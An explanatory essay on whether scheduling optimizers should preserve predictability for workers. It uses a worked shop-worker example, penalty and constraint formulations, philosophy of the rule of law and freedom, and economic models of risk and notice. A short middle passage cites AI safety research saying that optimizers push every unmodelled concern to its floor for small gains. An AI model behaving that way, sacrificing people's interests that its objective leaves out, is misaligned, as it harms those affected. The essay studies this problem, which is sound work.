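# Should AI optimizers preserve predictability for the people their decisions affect?

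## What predictability is and how an optimizer can reduce it

Employers, hospitals, delivery platforms and public agencies use software to decide who works when, what a job pays, which route a driver takes and how much a claimant receives. Such a program is an optimizer, which means it searches the available actions for the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as the lowest labor cost. The people its decisions affect have to arrange childcare, a second job or the rent, often before those decisions are final. Deciding later and revising more often can improve the program's score, but they also make these people's weeks harder to predict. It is an open question whether the objective should penalize that.

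Work schedules are the main example because they affect so many people. *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) puts the number of US shift workers (people who work fewer than 35 hours a week) at about 26 million in 2018. Shops and restaurants often staff themselves "just in time", adding and cutting shifts as demand changes. The same question comes up for patients whose operations a hospital's program reschedules, customers whose delivery slots shift, and benefit claimants whose payments an automated system recalculates.

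### Objectives, constraints and penalties

Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, writes an optimization problem in one line: maximize f(x) subject to x ∈ S. Here x is the thing to choose (a roster, say), f is the objective, and S is the set of choices that the constraints allow. A roster outside S is unavailable at any price. A penalty term works differently, since it leaves the roster available and charges for it. A scheduler that minimizes labor cost L and also pays for some unwanted effect P solves

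minimize L(x) + λ·P(x), subject to x ∈ S.

The penalty weight λ is an exchange rate. If P counts the hours that a manager changes late and λ is $5, the program will change an hour late whenever doing so saves more than $5. At λ = 0, late changes carry no penalty, and as λ grows without limit, the penalty behaves more and more like a constraint.

*A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (Zhang, Tang and Lau, 2025) uses all of these parts in a model of a 60-nurse surgical ward in Singapore. Some rules are constraints, such as that a nurse works at most one shift a day and never works a morning or afternoon shift the day after a night shift. Other rules can be broken at a penalty. The program can deny leave requests or schedule a single working day between two days off, but each instance adds to the total it is minimizing.

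Their model includes predictability as both a constraint and a penalty. The constraint is a hospital policy that caps how many different time slots (morning, afternoon, night) one nurse's roster may mix. The penalty applies to late changes. The program draws up a "here and now" roster before anyone knows the patient numbers, makes "wait and see" adjustments as the numbers come in, and incurs a penalty for every assignment that differs from the first roster.

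### Ana's three schedules

Ana, an invented shop worker, earns $16 an hour and averages 25 hours a week. Under Schedule A, she works 25 hours every week. Under Schedule B, she works either 15 or 35 hours, with equal probability, and the shop tells her which one three weeks ahead. Schedule C is the same as B, except that the shop tells her the night before the week begins. Her pay averages $400 a week under all three schedules, but under B and C each week pays either $240 or $560.

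People use "unpredictable" for at least four different things that could be wrong with such a schedule.

Variability is how much Ana's hours change over time, whether or not she knows about the changes in advance. It is zero in A and identical in B and C, where every week is 10 hours above or below her average. Fugiel (2022), in *Compensation for Unstable and Unpredictable Work Schedules*, measures it as the difference between a worker's longest and shortest weeks in the past month, divided by her usual hours. For Ana under B or C, this is (35 − 15)/25, or 80%, compared with the 25% that Fugiel treats as considerable.

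Ana's hours are unpredictable to the extent that she can't forecast them from what she knows when she has to plan. Suppose she must book a babysitter a week ahead. If H is her hours and I is the information she has on the day she books, variability is Var(H) and unpredictability is Var(H | I), the variance that remains after she uses that information. Var(H) is 100 squared hours under both B and C. Var(H | I) is 0 under B, because she already knows her hours, and still 100 under C. Unpredictability depends on the planning date. If Ana has to decide today whether to enroll in a course that starts in three months, B helps her no more than C does.

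(A worker might of course learn to guess. Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, checked how far guessing could go by training a machine-learning model on records from small US shops and restaurants. The model had each worker's past schedules and wages, facts about the business, and recent weather. Its forecasts of the next day's hours got only within 20% of the typical figure.)

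Notice is the time between learning of a decision and living with it. Short notice usually brings unpredictability, but each can occur without the other. If a manager posts the same roster every Sunday night, employees get only a few hours' notice but already know their shifts. Rosters posted three weeks ahead are still unpredictable if the manager keeps rewriting them. An optimizer can also set the notice itself. In *Notification Timing for On-Demand Personnel Scheduling* (2023), when each employee hears about open shifts is one of the program's decisions.

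Control also matters. If Ana chose her own 15-hour and 35-hour weeks at the last minute, around her exams, her hours would vary exactly as much as they do under C, but she would have little to complain about. Chiarenza writes in *Concluding Thoughts and Recommendations*, published for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, that the difference between flexibility and unpredictability is how much say workers have. Ana has no say in her hours under A, B or C.

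Fugiel sorts schedules into eight types by who controls them, how much notice workers get and how much their hours vary. When the employer is in control, he calls A "rigid", B "unstable" and C "erratic". If Ana always worked 25 hours but learned which days only the night before, her schedule would be "unpredictable", a word he uses only for that type. He estimates that about 10% of US employees born in the early 1980s had an erratic schedule in 2017.

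Coarser categories lose some of this detail. Gallup's *Work Schedules Fail Millions of U.S. Employees* rates a schedule as low-quality when the employee has no control over it and it lacks either predictability (two weeks' notice) or stability (weekly hours that stay within 25% over a month). B and C are both low-quality by this definition, although only C leaves Ana without a babysitter. The separate shares are more informative, with 27% of US employees lacking predictability, 28% lacking stability, and 41% having little or no control.

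### Why a cost-minimizer picks Schedule C

Suppose the shop needs either 15 or 35 hours from Ana each week, with equal chance, and loses $32 in sales for every needed hour it has not staffed. Three weeks ahead, the sales forecast correctly predicts which it will be 70% of the time. By the night before, it is always right. The program minimizes wages plus lost sales.

Under A, Ana works 25 hours whatever happens. In a slow week the shop pays her for 10 idle hours. In a busy week it runs 10 hours short and loses $320. Lost sales therefore average $160 a week, and the total is $560. (No other constant number of hours between 15 and 35 does better with these figures.)

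Under B, the program follows the early forecast and gets 30% of weeks wrong. In half of those weeks, the shop pays Ana to be idle. In the other half, 15% of all weeks, the shop is 20 hours short and loses $640 in sales. Lost sales therefore average $96 a week, which brings the total to $496.

Under C her hours match demand every time, there are no lost sales, and the total is $400.

The dollar figures are invented, but average wages are the same in all three schedules, so C is cheapest whenever unstaffed hours cost the shop money and the forecast improves with waiting. The $96 difference between B and C is what the shop gains by deciding late. The calculation leaves out what Ana loses. Fugiel compares the arrangement to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. The holder of a financial option pays a premium for that right,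 whereas under Schedule C the shop pays nothing for its option on 20 hours of Ana's week.

### Where fluctuating demand goes

Mark Spearman, co-author of the textbook *Factory Physics*, explains in Lean Blog's *Factory Physics Explained* (2007) that any mismatch between demand and production requires a buffer, and that the only three kinds are inventory, time and capacity. *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* presents the Law of Variability Buffering, which states that some combination of these buffers will absorb the variability whether or not anyone has planned for it.

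A shop can absorb swings in demand with inventory (goods on the shelf), customers' time (a queue at the till), or capacity (a spare cashier). It can also use cash, if the owner pays for idle hours out of reserves and lets profits vary. Workers' time can absorb the swings too. Idle hours on Tuesday can't be saved for Saturday, so either the shop pays for Ana's slack hours or she goes unpaid for them. Under C, she keeps 35 hours open every week and the shop pays only for the ones it uses, so her unused hours are spare capacity that doesn't appear on the payroll.

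A cost-minimizing program uses these buffers in order, from cheapest to most expensive. Stock ties up money, an idle cashier costs $16 an hour, and customers in a queue may leave. If the objective has no term for notice, the program treats Ana's open hours as free and uses them first.

AI safety researchers have described the same pattern in general terms. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, warned that an objective covering only one aspect of the world is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, people care about a set of attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimization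 settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

The theorem describes the end point, not the order of events, and it depends on the assumption that attributes compete. In a shop with perfectly steady demand, notice doesn't compete with anything, so a cost-minimizer has no reason to withhold it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the end point may not be bad. That depends largely on where the floor is. If a law guarantees two weeks' notice, that becomes the floor, and we should expect the optimizer to give exactly two weeks.

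*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that true preferences are too complex to codify exactly, so designers cannot list everything that matters and an agent ends up with a proxy. The rewards in that paper depend only on outcomes. If a designer records outcomes as hours worked and dollars paid, such rewards cannot distinguish B from C.

Payroll data show changes in demand reaching workers in about this way. Farkas used records on nearly a million people to compare the hours on employees' schedules one day ahead with the hours they then worked. The gap widened by 4 to 35% on rainy days and by 1 to 15% on abnormally hot or cold ones. It also grew by roughly 45 minutes a week after large minimum-wage increases. The price ordering would lead us to expect this, because these increases make an idle hour more expensive for the employer without changing the cost of late notice.

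But customers cause only some of the swings. Equitable Growth, a research organization in Washington, lists product shipments, customer traffic and weather as triggers for last-minute changes, and companies at least partly control shipments. Susan Lambert and Julia Henly, whose studies of large retailers Chiarenza summarizes, found that demand can vary far less than businesses think, and a field experiment at the clothing chain Gap also suggested causes inside the company. Ana's example overstates the conflict to the extent that a shop causes its own swings, because such a shop could give three weeks' notice for less than $96.

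### A predictable program can still produce Schedule C

In AI research, "predictability" often describes the AI system itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of an AI system, such as its performance and safety. In one example, six self-driving systems have the same average success rate. A system whose failures depend on how winding the road is would be preferable to one whose failures follow no visible pattern, because passengers could tell in advance which trips to avoid.

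Now suppose a scheduler, with no randomness or learning, gives Ana 35 hours if the final sales forecast for the week is above a fixed line and 15 hours otherwise. An engineer who has the forecast can predict the output with certainty, but Ana doesn't have it, so she gets Schedule C. The reverse is also possible. If a program draws her hours by lottery and publishes the results three months ahead, its engineers can't predict the draw, but Ana is better informed than she is under Schedule B. Ana therefore learns nothing about her week from an assurance that a scheduling system behaves predictably.

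### Three possible answers

One answer is a penalty term, and the choice of what to penalize matters as much as the size of λ. The program could pay for each hour by which Ana's week differs from what she could have forecast two weeks ahead (10 hours under C, none under A or B). Or it could pay for each hour by which her week differs from her 25-hour average (10 hours under both B and C). If it has to choose among the three schedules, the weekly totals are:

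| Schedule | No penalty | $12 per hour of unpredictability | $12 per hour of variability | $20 per hour of variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $560 | $560 | $560 | $560 |
| B | $496 | $496 | $616 | $696 |
| C | $400 | $520 | $520 | $600 |

With a charge on unpredictability, the program switches from C to B once λ passes $9.60. With a charge on variability, it stays with C until λ reaches $16, then switches to A without ever choosing B. A designer who wanted Ana to have notice, but penalized variability because it was easier to measure, would get either no improvement or a fixed schedule that costs the shop $64 a week more than B.

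Another answer is a hard constraint that forbids changes inside two weeks. This rules out C, so the program picks B. Nobody has to work out λ, which is a large practical advantage, but the shop gives up $96 a week whether avoiding the uncertainty is worth $5 or $200 to Ana.

The last answer is to add nothing beyond pay. If late notice bothers Ana, she will hold out for a higher wage before she accepts C, and the labor-cost term will already include that premium. This works only if Ana could take a job elsewhere. Fugiel looked for such a premium in survey data from 2011 to 2018 and did not find one. Workers with unstable and unpredictable schedules also reported lower job satisfaction, so the lack of a premium is probably not a sign of indifference.

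## Moral arguments for and against a claim to predictability

Even if late notice burdens Ana and her wage doesn't make up for it, the shop may not owe her notice, since employers do many things that burden employees without wronging them. Philosophers have offered several reasons why people with power over others should act predictably, but most of them were writing about governments, so their reasons may not all apply to a shop. They also disagree about whether the outcome (Ana's hours) or the rule that produces it should be predictable.

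### Bentham on expectation

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought that lawyers had badly neglected expectation. Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People can form a general plan of conduct only because they have expectations about the future.
2. Defeating an expectation causes a pain of its own, on top of any other loss.
3. The purpose of law is happiness.
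4. So events that depend on the law should match the expectations that the law has created.

Bentham's *Pannomial Fragments* defines the "pain of disappointment" as what people feel when wealth, or any other kind of prosperity, leaves their "possession or expectancy" without their consent. From this he derives a "disappointment-preventing principle". His advice on legal change supports giving notice. When a law has to defeat expectations, he recommends that it take effect at a distant date, so that people "will have leisure to prepare".

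The premise about planning and the premise about pain support different policies. Under Schedule C, Ana knows that any week may bring 15 hours or 35. If the shop never announces a roster until the last night, she has very little to be disappointed about because she expects no particular hours, but she also can't plan. The Singapore nurse-rostering model penalizes every departure from a first roster, which is close to penalizing disappointment, and a program could avoid that penalty by publishing no first roster. A penalty on whatever Ana could not have forecast two weeks ahead doesn't have this loophole.

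Bentham's definition covers only losses without consent, and Ana might consent to late notice if she were paid for it. Suppose Schedule C costs her $60 a week more than B in babysitting fees and aggravation. C saves the shop $96, so the shop could offer her an extra $70. She would come out $10 ahead and the shop $26 ahead. One objection to a constraint against late changes is therefore that it would forbid a deal both of them want.

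This seems right, but only if Ana can refuse and the shop actually pays. Whether wages already include such a premium is an empirical question. The deal also leaves out the babysitter, who now learns the night before whether she has work, and Ana can't consent for her.

### Legitimate expectations

Public agencies often create expectations and then change their policies. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, Brown asks when the people affected can fairly complain. By his definition, a legitimate expectation involves a prediction that someone will do something and a justified belief that they should.

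Philosophers disagree about what supplies the justification. If it has to be a law, as Bentham mostly assumed, then long-standing customs don't count, and it is unclear why laws should be special. If it has to be justice, hardly anyone in an unjust society has a legitimate expectation of anything. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha appeal instead to the legitimacy of the government, which implies that a legitimate government can lawfully change its rules and owe nothing to people who relied on the old ones. Brown rejects all three accounts and argues from responsibility:

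1. An agency has taken on the job of deciding something that matters to a person, who therefore has to take the agency's lead.
2. The agency caused the person to believe that it would act in a certain way.
3. So the person is justified in holding that it should act in that way.
4. So the agency has a prima facie duty to do so, meaning a duty that stronger reasons can override.

The agency can cause the belief intentionally, by promising something, or negligently, by failing to warn people about a change it knows is coming. It can also cause it inadvertently through past practice, though Brown thinks this justifies only an expectation of fair procedure.

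One of Brown's cases concerns Trafford Council in England, which was paying for a man's care. The council's policy normally ruled out using the money to employ a relative from the same household. The council knew by mid-2012 that the money was going to such a relative, but it did nothing for a year, then gave four weeks' notice that it would stop paying. The ombudsman found that the council's silence had created a legitimate expectation. Brown contrasts this with investors in Greek government bonds who sued the European Central Bank and lost. The bank had made only general statements and had said clearly that it couldn't control the outcome.

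The bond case exposes a weakness in applying Brown's argument to Ana, because a shop that prints "subject to change" on every roster has taken a reasonable step to stop her from relying on it. Brown also doubts that the duty to warn extends to ordinary businesses, although he allows that his account might cover a private body with a role like a public agency's. His argument therefore applies fairly directly to a benefits system that recalculates payments, but Ana's claim is weaker unless the shop has promised her something.

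A more general objection is that protecting expectations favors people who already have something worth expecting. Suppose Ben works at the same shop, and a manager promised him weekday mornings ten years ago. Someone's hours have to change with demand, and if the program protects Ben's, Ana's have to change instead. Philosophers who hold that only just arrangements create legitimate expectations can reply that Ben has none if his arrangement is unfair. Allen Buchanan reads John Rawls's theory this way. On that reading, expectations can lose their legitimacy as soon as new information shows the arrangement to be unjust.

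Brown replies more moderately that justice may override Ben's expectation, but some of its legitimacy remains, and the employer may still owe him compensation or an early warning. This treats Ben sensibly but gives Ana nothing. The objection is therefore strong against penalizing changes from last year's roster, but much weaker against penalizing unpredictability, because that penalty would protect Ben and Ana on the same terms.

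In a separate essay, Brown defends letting agencies frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good, provided they pay adequate compensation. A penalty term also allows such changes, but it compensates no one because it is only a number in the program's calculation. With λ at $6 per hour of unpredictability, the program still picks Schedule C, at a score of $460 against $496 for B. The score for C includes a $60 penalty that the shop never pays, and Ana gets her usual pay and the late notice. To satisfy Brown, the shop would have to pay her that money.

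### Rules that people can plan around

The ideal of the rule of law supports predictability more directly. Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, used it against central economic planning:

1. Only individuals fully know their own circumstances.
2. They can use this knowledge in their plans only if they can predict the government actions that affect those plans.
3. Government actions are predictable only if rules fix them in advance, independently of the circumstances of the moment.
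4. So the government should act through general rules that it has announced beforehand.

An authority that pursues particular results has to keep making new decisions as the facts change, so "the more the state 'plans,' the more difficult planning becomes for the individual". A scheduler that picks Schedule C closely fits this description.

Still, the argument supports Ana less than it first appears to. Hayek was concerned with coercion by the state, and Ana can at least resign from a shop. He also wanted the rules themselves to be predictable, and says outright that the effects of good general rules on particular people will be unforeseeable. If the shop announced the fixed forecast rule that produces Schedule C, the rule would be general and public, but Ana would still find out her hours the night before. She needs a rule about timing, such as "no changes inside two weeks".

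Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, examined what makes rules usable through the story of an inept king called Rex. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes the story, which illustrates eight ways to fail to make law. Several would be familiar to shift workers. Rex can keep the rules from the people who must follow them, apply new ones retroactively, change them so often that nobody can use them to guide their actions, or announce one thing and do another. On this view, a roster that a manager rewrites every night fails to serve its purpose as a roster, which is a more serious fault than inconvenience.

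#### Predictably bad treatment

Predictable treatment can also be bad. Under a hypothetical Schedule D, Ana would work 10 hours every week for $160. Her schedule would have no variability or unpredictability, but she would earn less than the $240 she makes in the worst week under Schedule C.

Joseph Raz, one of the main theorists of the rule of law, would accept the point. *Lost Virtue* (2018) explains that he distinguishes the rule of law from the rule of good law and considers its requirements formal and procedural. He compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which helps the knife cut whatever someone uses it on. In later work, Raz gave more weight to officials' intentions. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, he means that officials must act with the attitude required by the purposes of political power. Predictability alone would not meet that standard.

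Hayek comes close to rejecting the objection. He thinks applying a rule without exception often matters more than the rule's content, as with which side of the road to drive on. That example works because drivers only need to choose the same side, but Ana cares a great deal whether her fixed number is 10 or 25. An objective that penalizes unpredictability therefore also needs terms for her pay and total hours.

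#### Fair lotteries

If Ana and Ben both want Christmas Eve off and have equally good claims, drawing lots may be the fair way to decide, and the draw is fair partly because nobody can predict it. In a related remark, Hayek says that impartiality means having no answer to the kind of question that we settle by tossing a coin.

But a fair draw only has to be unpredictable until it takes place, so the shop can hold it in September. A penalty on what workers can't forecast two weeks ahead would not affect this lottery, whereas a ban on all randomness would rule it out. The objection is stronger where surprise is useful up to the last minute, as with spot inspections. Those are a reasonable exception, but they are not much like a work schedule.

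### The foresight condition

The arguments so far came from people thinking about laws. Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, applies the idea directly to software that manages people. He argues:

1. People's desires, values and commitments make them who they are.
2. They express these through their choices.
3. To be free, they need enough freedom from social obstacles to make such choices.
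4. A choice is free only if the person can reasonably foresee its consequences. (This is the foresight condition.)
5. Management by algorithm makes consequences harder to foresee.
6. So it threatens the freedom of the people it manages.

The first three premises come from a feminist theory of freedom as the "choosing subject". Donoghue argues only that this theory brings out a particular danger, not that it is better than its rivals. Someone who thinks freedom is just the absence of interference could stop at the fourth premise.

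He supports that premise with a thought experiment about a restaurant. P wants to improve her health, so she orders the healthiest dish on the menu. The dish that arrives is never the one she ordered and seems to have no connection with it, but she has to eat it. Her choices no longer serve her goals, so they no longer express anything about her.

The example combines two separate problems, because P can't foresee her meal and can't control it. If the kitchen chose a month of meals at random and published them in advance, P would know exactly what was coming and still not get her salad. Foresight would have some value, since she could skip the restaurant on burger days. But much of what seems wrong in the story is that her order makes no difference. Under Schedule B, Ana is in the same position as P with the published menu.

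Donoghue admits that he sets no threshold for how much foresight is "reasonable". He thinks his argument needs only the claim that more foresight is better. That claim is enough to justify some positive λ, but not a constraint, which requires a threshold. It also doesn't settle whether three days' notice makes Ana's choices free or only somewhat freer.

He gives two explanations of how algorithms erode foresight, which he calls the technical face and the social face of the problem.

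#### The technical face

Someone who knows the rules in a traditional program, such as tax software, can predict its output. Machine-learning systems learn their own decision rules from data, and even their developers often can't trace them. Donoghue adopts the writer Kartik Hosanagar's idea that systems become less predictable as they get better at handling new situations. The example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that at first looked like a mistake. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat it 100–0 with moves that commentators called "alien". Donoghue argues that drivers whose pay and job offers come from such systems can't tell what their choices will lead to.

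Donoghue argues that explanations of the system's decisions are a limited remedy for unpredictability, because most techniques explain a decision after the system has made it, and the worker needed to know beforehand. The system may also have changed by then, so the explanation may not help the worker predict the next decision.

This reply is convincing about explanations, but it doesn't show that a complex system must leave people unable to foresee its decisions. A neural network that nobody understands could produce Ana's roster and publish it three weeks ahead. Donoghue imagines a message telling a driver to accept 90% of trips between 4 and 7 p.m. to qualify for better earnings next week. If the platform bound itself to honor that message, the driver would know in advance how to qualify, however opaque the model behind it. The worker needs a commitment, and opacity matters mainly because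 it makes the lack of one harder to cope with.

#### The social face

Donoghue's social argument, which is less familiar, is that people are good at predicting other people and lose this advantage when software replaces a manager. Employees know the unwritten rules that their manager also grew up with, such as going easy on someone's first day. They can imagine how the manager will see a situation, pick up hints, compare notes with colleagues and notice when the boss is in a bad mood. Replacing the manager may also deprive workers of someone they can argue with, and of the grievance procedures and tribunals that make unjustified discipline less likely.

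He acknowledges that human managers can be arbitrary too, but argues that employees learn to work around a bad manager. They can wait for a better day to ask for a raise, for example, which they can't do with an algorithm.

It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the software. Donoghue's evidence includes his interviews with British couriers, among whom the standard employees had unions and access to employment tribunals, while the platform workers were independent contractors. He describes the platform relationship as algorithmic management plus contractor status, so the legal status could explain much of the difference. His claim that algorithms have no exposure to social context is also weaker now that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about such situations, though they may apply what they learn inconsistently. And Ana's problem could arise without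 an algorithm, since a friendly human manager can also text her a new shift at 10 p.m.

### Arbitrary power

Donoghue mentions and then sets aside another complaint, that algorithms can hold arbitrary power over people. This complaint rests on the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this theory, people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. If a shop can change Ana's schedule for the week whenever it likes, and she can't refuse or appeal, she is unfree on this view even in the weeks when nothing changes.

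Older writers connected the complaints about arbitrary power and unpredictability much more closely. John Locke contrasted standing laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that his central worry was not knowing what one could rely on. For Pettit, either arbitrary power or unpredictability can exist without the other. The kind master may be very predictable and still dominate the people under him. If Ana and her colleagues vote to assign holiday shifts by lottery, they can't predict the result, but nobody dominates them.

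So the republican argument supports predictability only indirectly, by supporting limits on the employer. How strongly it does so depends on what makes power arbitrary, which republicans dispute. On one view, which Donoghue describes in a note, procedures that constrain power are enough. An enforceable two-week rule would then help Ana considerably. Others hold that power must also serve the interests of the people under it, or be controlled by them. On that view, notice alone leaves most of the problem unsolved.

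A penalty term does badly on either view, because the shop chooses λ and can set it to zero next month without telling anyone. The same is true of a constraint the shop writes into its own software. Republicans would want a limit the shop can't remove by itself, such as a law or a union contract.

### Good in itself, or good for what it allows

Most of these arguments value predictability for its effects. Bentham wants people to be able to plan and to avoid pain, and Hayek wants them to be able to use what they know. The foresight condition is different because Donoghue calls foresight a constitutive part of freedom, so losing it makes a person less free even if no plan goes wrong and nothing else follows. This is close to, but not quite, the claim that predictability is good in itself. On the opposing side, García Manrique (2007), in *Autonomy and the Rule of Law*, defines the rule of law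 by people's ability to predict how officials will use power, and denies that the rule of law gets moral value from its link to autonomy.

The disagreement affects how large λ should be. Suppose three workers each face 10 hours of unpredictability a week under Schedule C. This unpredictability costs Ana $60 a week, a single father $150, and a retired teacher with no fixed plans nothing. If predictability matters only for its effects, the right values of λ are $6, $15 and $0 per hour. The program switches from C to B only when λ is above $9.60, so only the father gets notice. If predictability is also worth $5 an hour in itself, the values rise to $11, $20 and $5, and Ana gets notice too.

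A welfarist, who thinks that only people's well-being ultimately matters, will object to the extra $5 because the $60 already includes any harm that late notice does to Ana's well-being. This is a good objection to the extra $5, but not to having a penalty at all. The shop's objective includes wages and lost sales but not Ana's well-being, so a welfarist designer who can't measure her well-being directly should want a penalty for unpredictability as a stand-in.

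The welfarist also has to measure the $60 carefully. After two years of Schedule C, Ana may have stopped enrolling in courses or making other commitments. Late notice now disrupts very few plans, so its measured cost falls, and the program gives her even less notice. On Donoghue's view, her loss is as large as ever. A welfarist can reach the same conclusion by counting the plans she would have made, but these are much harder to observe than a canceled babysitter.

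Whether people value predictability for its own sake or for its effects, they could favor either a constraint or a penalty. People often trade off things they value for their own sake, so intrinsic value may only justify a larger penalty weight, λ. Someone who cares only about effects may prefer a constraint because nobody knows what λ should be, or because managers would choose a number that suits them.

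An absolute constraint is difficult to defend on any of these grounds. It would stop a hospital from calling in nurses after a train crash, and it would block the $70 deal. A constraint that Ana can waive is easier to defend. The program could change her hours with less than two weeks' notice only if she agreed to a price for the change, which would give her some control as well as notice. But if she can't afford to lose the job, her agreement may not mean much.

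## Economic models of the cost of variance and short notice

A penalty term and a constraint that workers can waive both need a price for late notice. The $60 a week that Schedule C cost Ana was invented, but economists can derive such prices from assumptions about how people spend and save. Their standard formula gives the cost of variable pay, and a smaller literature covers the cost of learning about the changes late.

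### The cost of uneven pay

An extra $100 helps Ana more in a $240 week than in a $560 week. Economists express this with a utility function u(c), which rises with spending c, but more slowly as c grows. Suppose for now that Ana spends exactly what she earns each week. Her certainty equivalent is the steady weekly pay that would give her the same average utility as her fluctuating pay. The risk premium π is her $400 average pay minus that amount.

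If her pay is μ + ε, where ε averages zero and has variance σ², then

u(μ − π) = E[u(μ + ε)].

For modest swings, a Taylor expansion turns the left side into u(μ) − π·u′(μ) and the right side into u(μ) + ½σ²·u″(μ). Setting these equal gives π ≈ ½σ²·(−u″(μ)/u′(μ)). In the family of utility functions that economists use most, −u″(c)/u′(c) equals γ/c, so

π ≈ γσ²/(2μ).

Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as spending rises. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much.

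Under both B and C, μ is $400 and σ is $160. At γ = 2, the premium is 2 × 25,600 / 800, or $64 a week, so Ana would accept a steady $336 instead. (The approximation happens to be exact here. Utility at γ = 2 is −1/c, and the average of −1/240 and −1/560 is −1/336.) With square-root utility (γ = ½), she would want a steady wage of about $383, so the uneven pay costs her only about $17 a week.

A payroll record doesn't show Ana's γ, and these two ordinary choices differ almost fourfold. Ganong, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Earnings Instability*, apply a version of the formula to US hourly workers. They use γ = 2 because it is fairly standard in research on business cycles, but concede it may be too high for swings that last only a month.

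The premium grows with the square of the swing. If Ana's weeks varied by 5 hours instead of 10, σ would be $80 and the premium would drop to $16. A flat charge per hour of variability therefore overcharges small swings relative to large ones.

The premium also has surprisingly little effect on the shop's choice. Spread over the 10 hours by which Ana's week differs from her average, $64 comes to $6.40 an hour, well below the $16 at which the program stops choosing Schedule C. And since B and C have the same σ, the premium is no reason to prefer B to C.

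### What saving changes

Few people spend exactly what they earn each week. Under Schedule B, Ana knows at the start of a month what she will earn in each of its four weeks. If she has $320 in the bank to cover any bad weeks that come first, she can spend the four-week average every week. Averaging four independent weeks cuts the variance of her spending to a quarter, which lowers the cost at γ = 2 from $64 a week to about $17.

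A penalty on variance does not account for this. Suppose a designer has already ruled out C and charges B the full $64 for its variability. B then comes to $496 + $64 = $560, the same as A, and any higher charge would make the program choose A. But if B actually costs Ana $17, the combined cost is $513, and choosing A wastes $47 a week on steadiness that she has mostly arranged for herself.

Many hourly workers can't do what Ana does here. According to the JPMorganChase Institute's *Earnings instability* (2025), their monthly pay changes by at least 21% in one month out of four, which is often more than they have in their checking accounts. Some have a partner's earnings to fall back on. Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues found in *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling* (2025) that adding up earnings within households reduced volatility by 12 to 35%. A roster that is expensive for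 one worker can therefore be nearly harmless for another.

Ganong and colleagues estimated how much pay volatility carries over into spending. They linked paychecks to spending in bank accounts and looked at, among other things, workers who moved between employers with steadier and less steady pay. In the JPMorganChase Institute's summary, a 10-percentage-point rise in earnings instability raises spending instability by 2.3 points. The effect was much stronger in households with little cash. Ganong and colleagues used their estimates in the risk-premium formula and got a cost of about 4 to 7% of income for the median hourly worker, which would be $16 to $28 a week on Ana's pay.

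That range is less certain than it looks. If a quarter of the swings in pay reached spending and nothing else made spending fluctuate, the formula would give only about 0.3% of income. The estimate is higher because spending already fluctuates for other reasons, and the formula squares fluctuations, so an extra swing adds more when it comes on top of existing ones. Ganong and colleagues also write only "evidence" in the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research version, but "causal evidence" in the University of Chicago version.

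### Why early news has its own value

Suppose Ana has no savings and cannot borrow. She earns $400 this week and will earn either $240 or $560 next week. Her γ is 2.

If the shop tells her now, she can spend $320 each week if the news is bad, or $400 and then $560 if it is good. She would rather spend $480 in both weeks after good news, but she can't borrow. If the shop tells her only when this week is over, her best plan is to spend about $360 this week and save $40, which leaves her $280 or $600 for the second week. Early news is as good to her as a steady $380 a week, and late news is as good as $371. The mean and variance of her pay are the same in both cases, so the difference, about $18 over the two weeks, is the value of notice.

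Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, made the general point that if people have to decide how much to spend before a gamble resolves, its value to them depends on when they learn the outcome, as well as on the possible payoffs and their probabilities. This is true even for someone indifferent to suspense.

The $40 that Ana holds back is precautionary saving. In *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty*, Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich (2003) studied how such saving changes when people expect to learn about their future income sooner. If the interest rate matches the rate at which people discount the future, earlier news leads them to spend more today if and only if their marginal utility is convex, meaning that the value of an extra dollar falls ever more slowly as spending rises. The intuition, according to a later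 summary of the paper, is that early news lets people spread a risk over more time.

Still, $18 is much less than the $96 that the shop gains by deciding late. Under these assumptions, if Ana used notice only to smooth her spending, it would not be worth enough to her to pay the shop to decide early. Most of the case for notice has to come from decisions that a model of spending leaves out, such as booking the babysitter.

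Those decisions are hard for an employer to see. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, analyze people who seem to care about when they learn something for its own sake. They show that such people can look exactly like people who take an unobserved action between two pieces of news. A scheduling program that has only payroll data cannot see such actions, so it might mistake Ana's dislike of late rosters for a matter of taste when she is losing a deposit.

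*An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty* (Ai, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the welfare gain from resolving a small uncertainty early equals the strength of a person's preference for early news multiplied by the conditional variance of their future utility. That variance has the same form as Var(H | I), the measure of how unpredictable Ana's hours are, which suggests that a penalty on unpredictability should also grow with the square of the surprise. The paper shows how to estimate the strength of the preference from asset prices, but those estimates may not apply well to shop workers.

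#### Commitments

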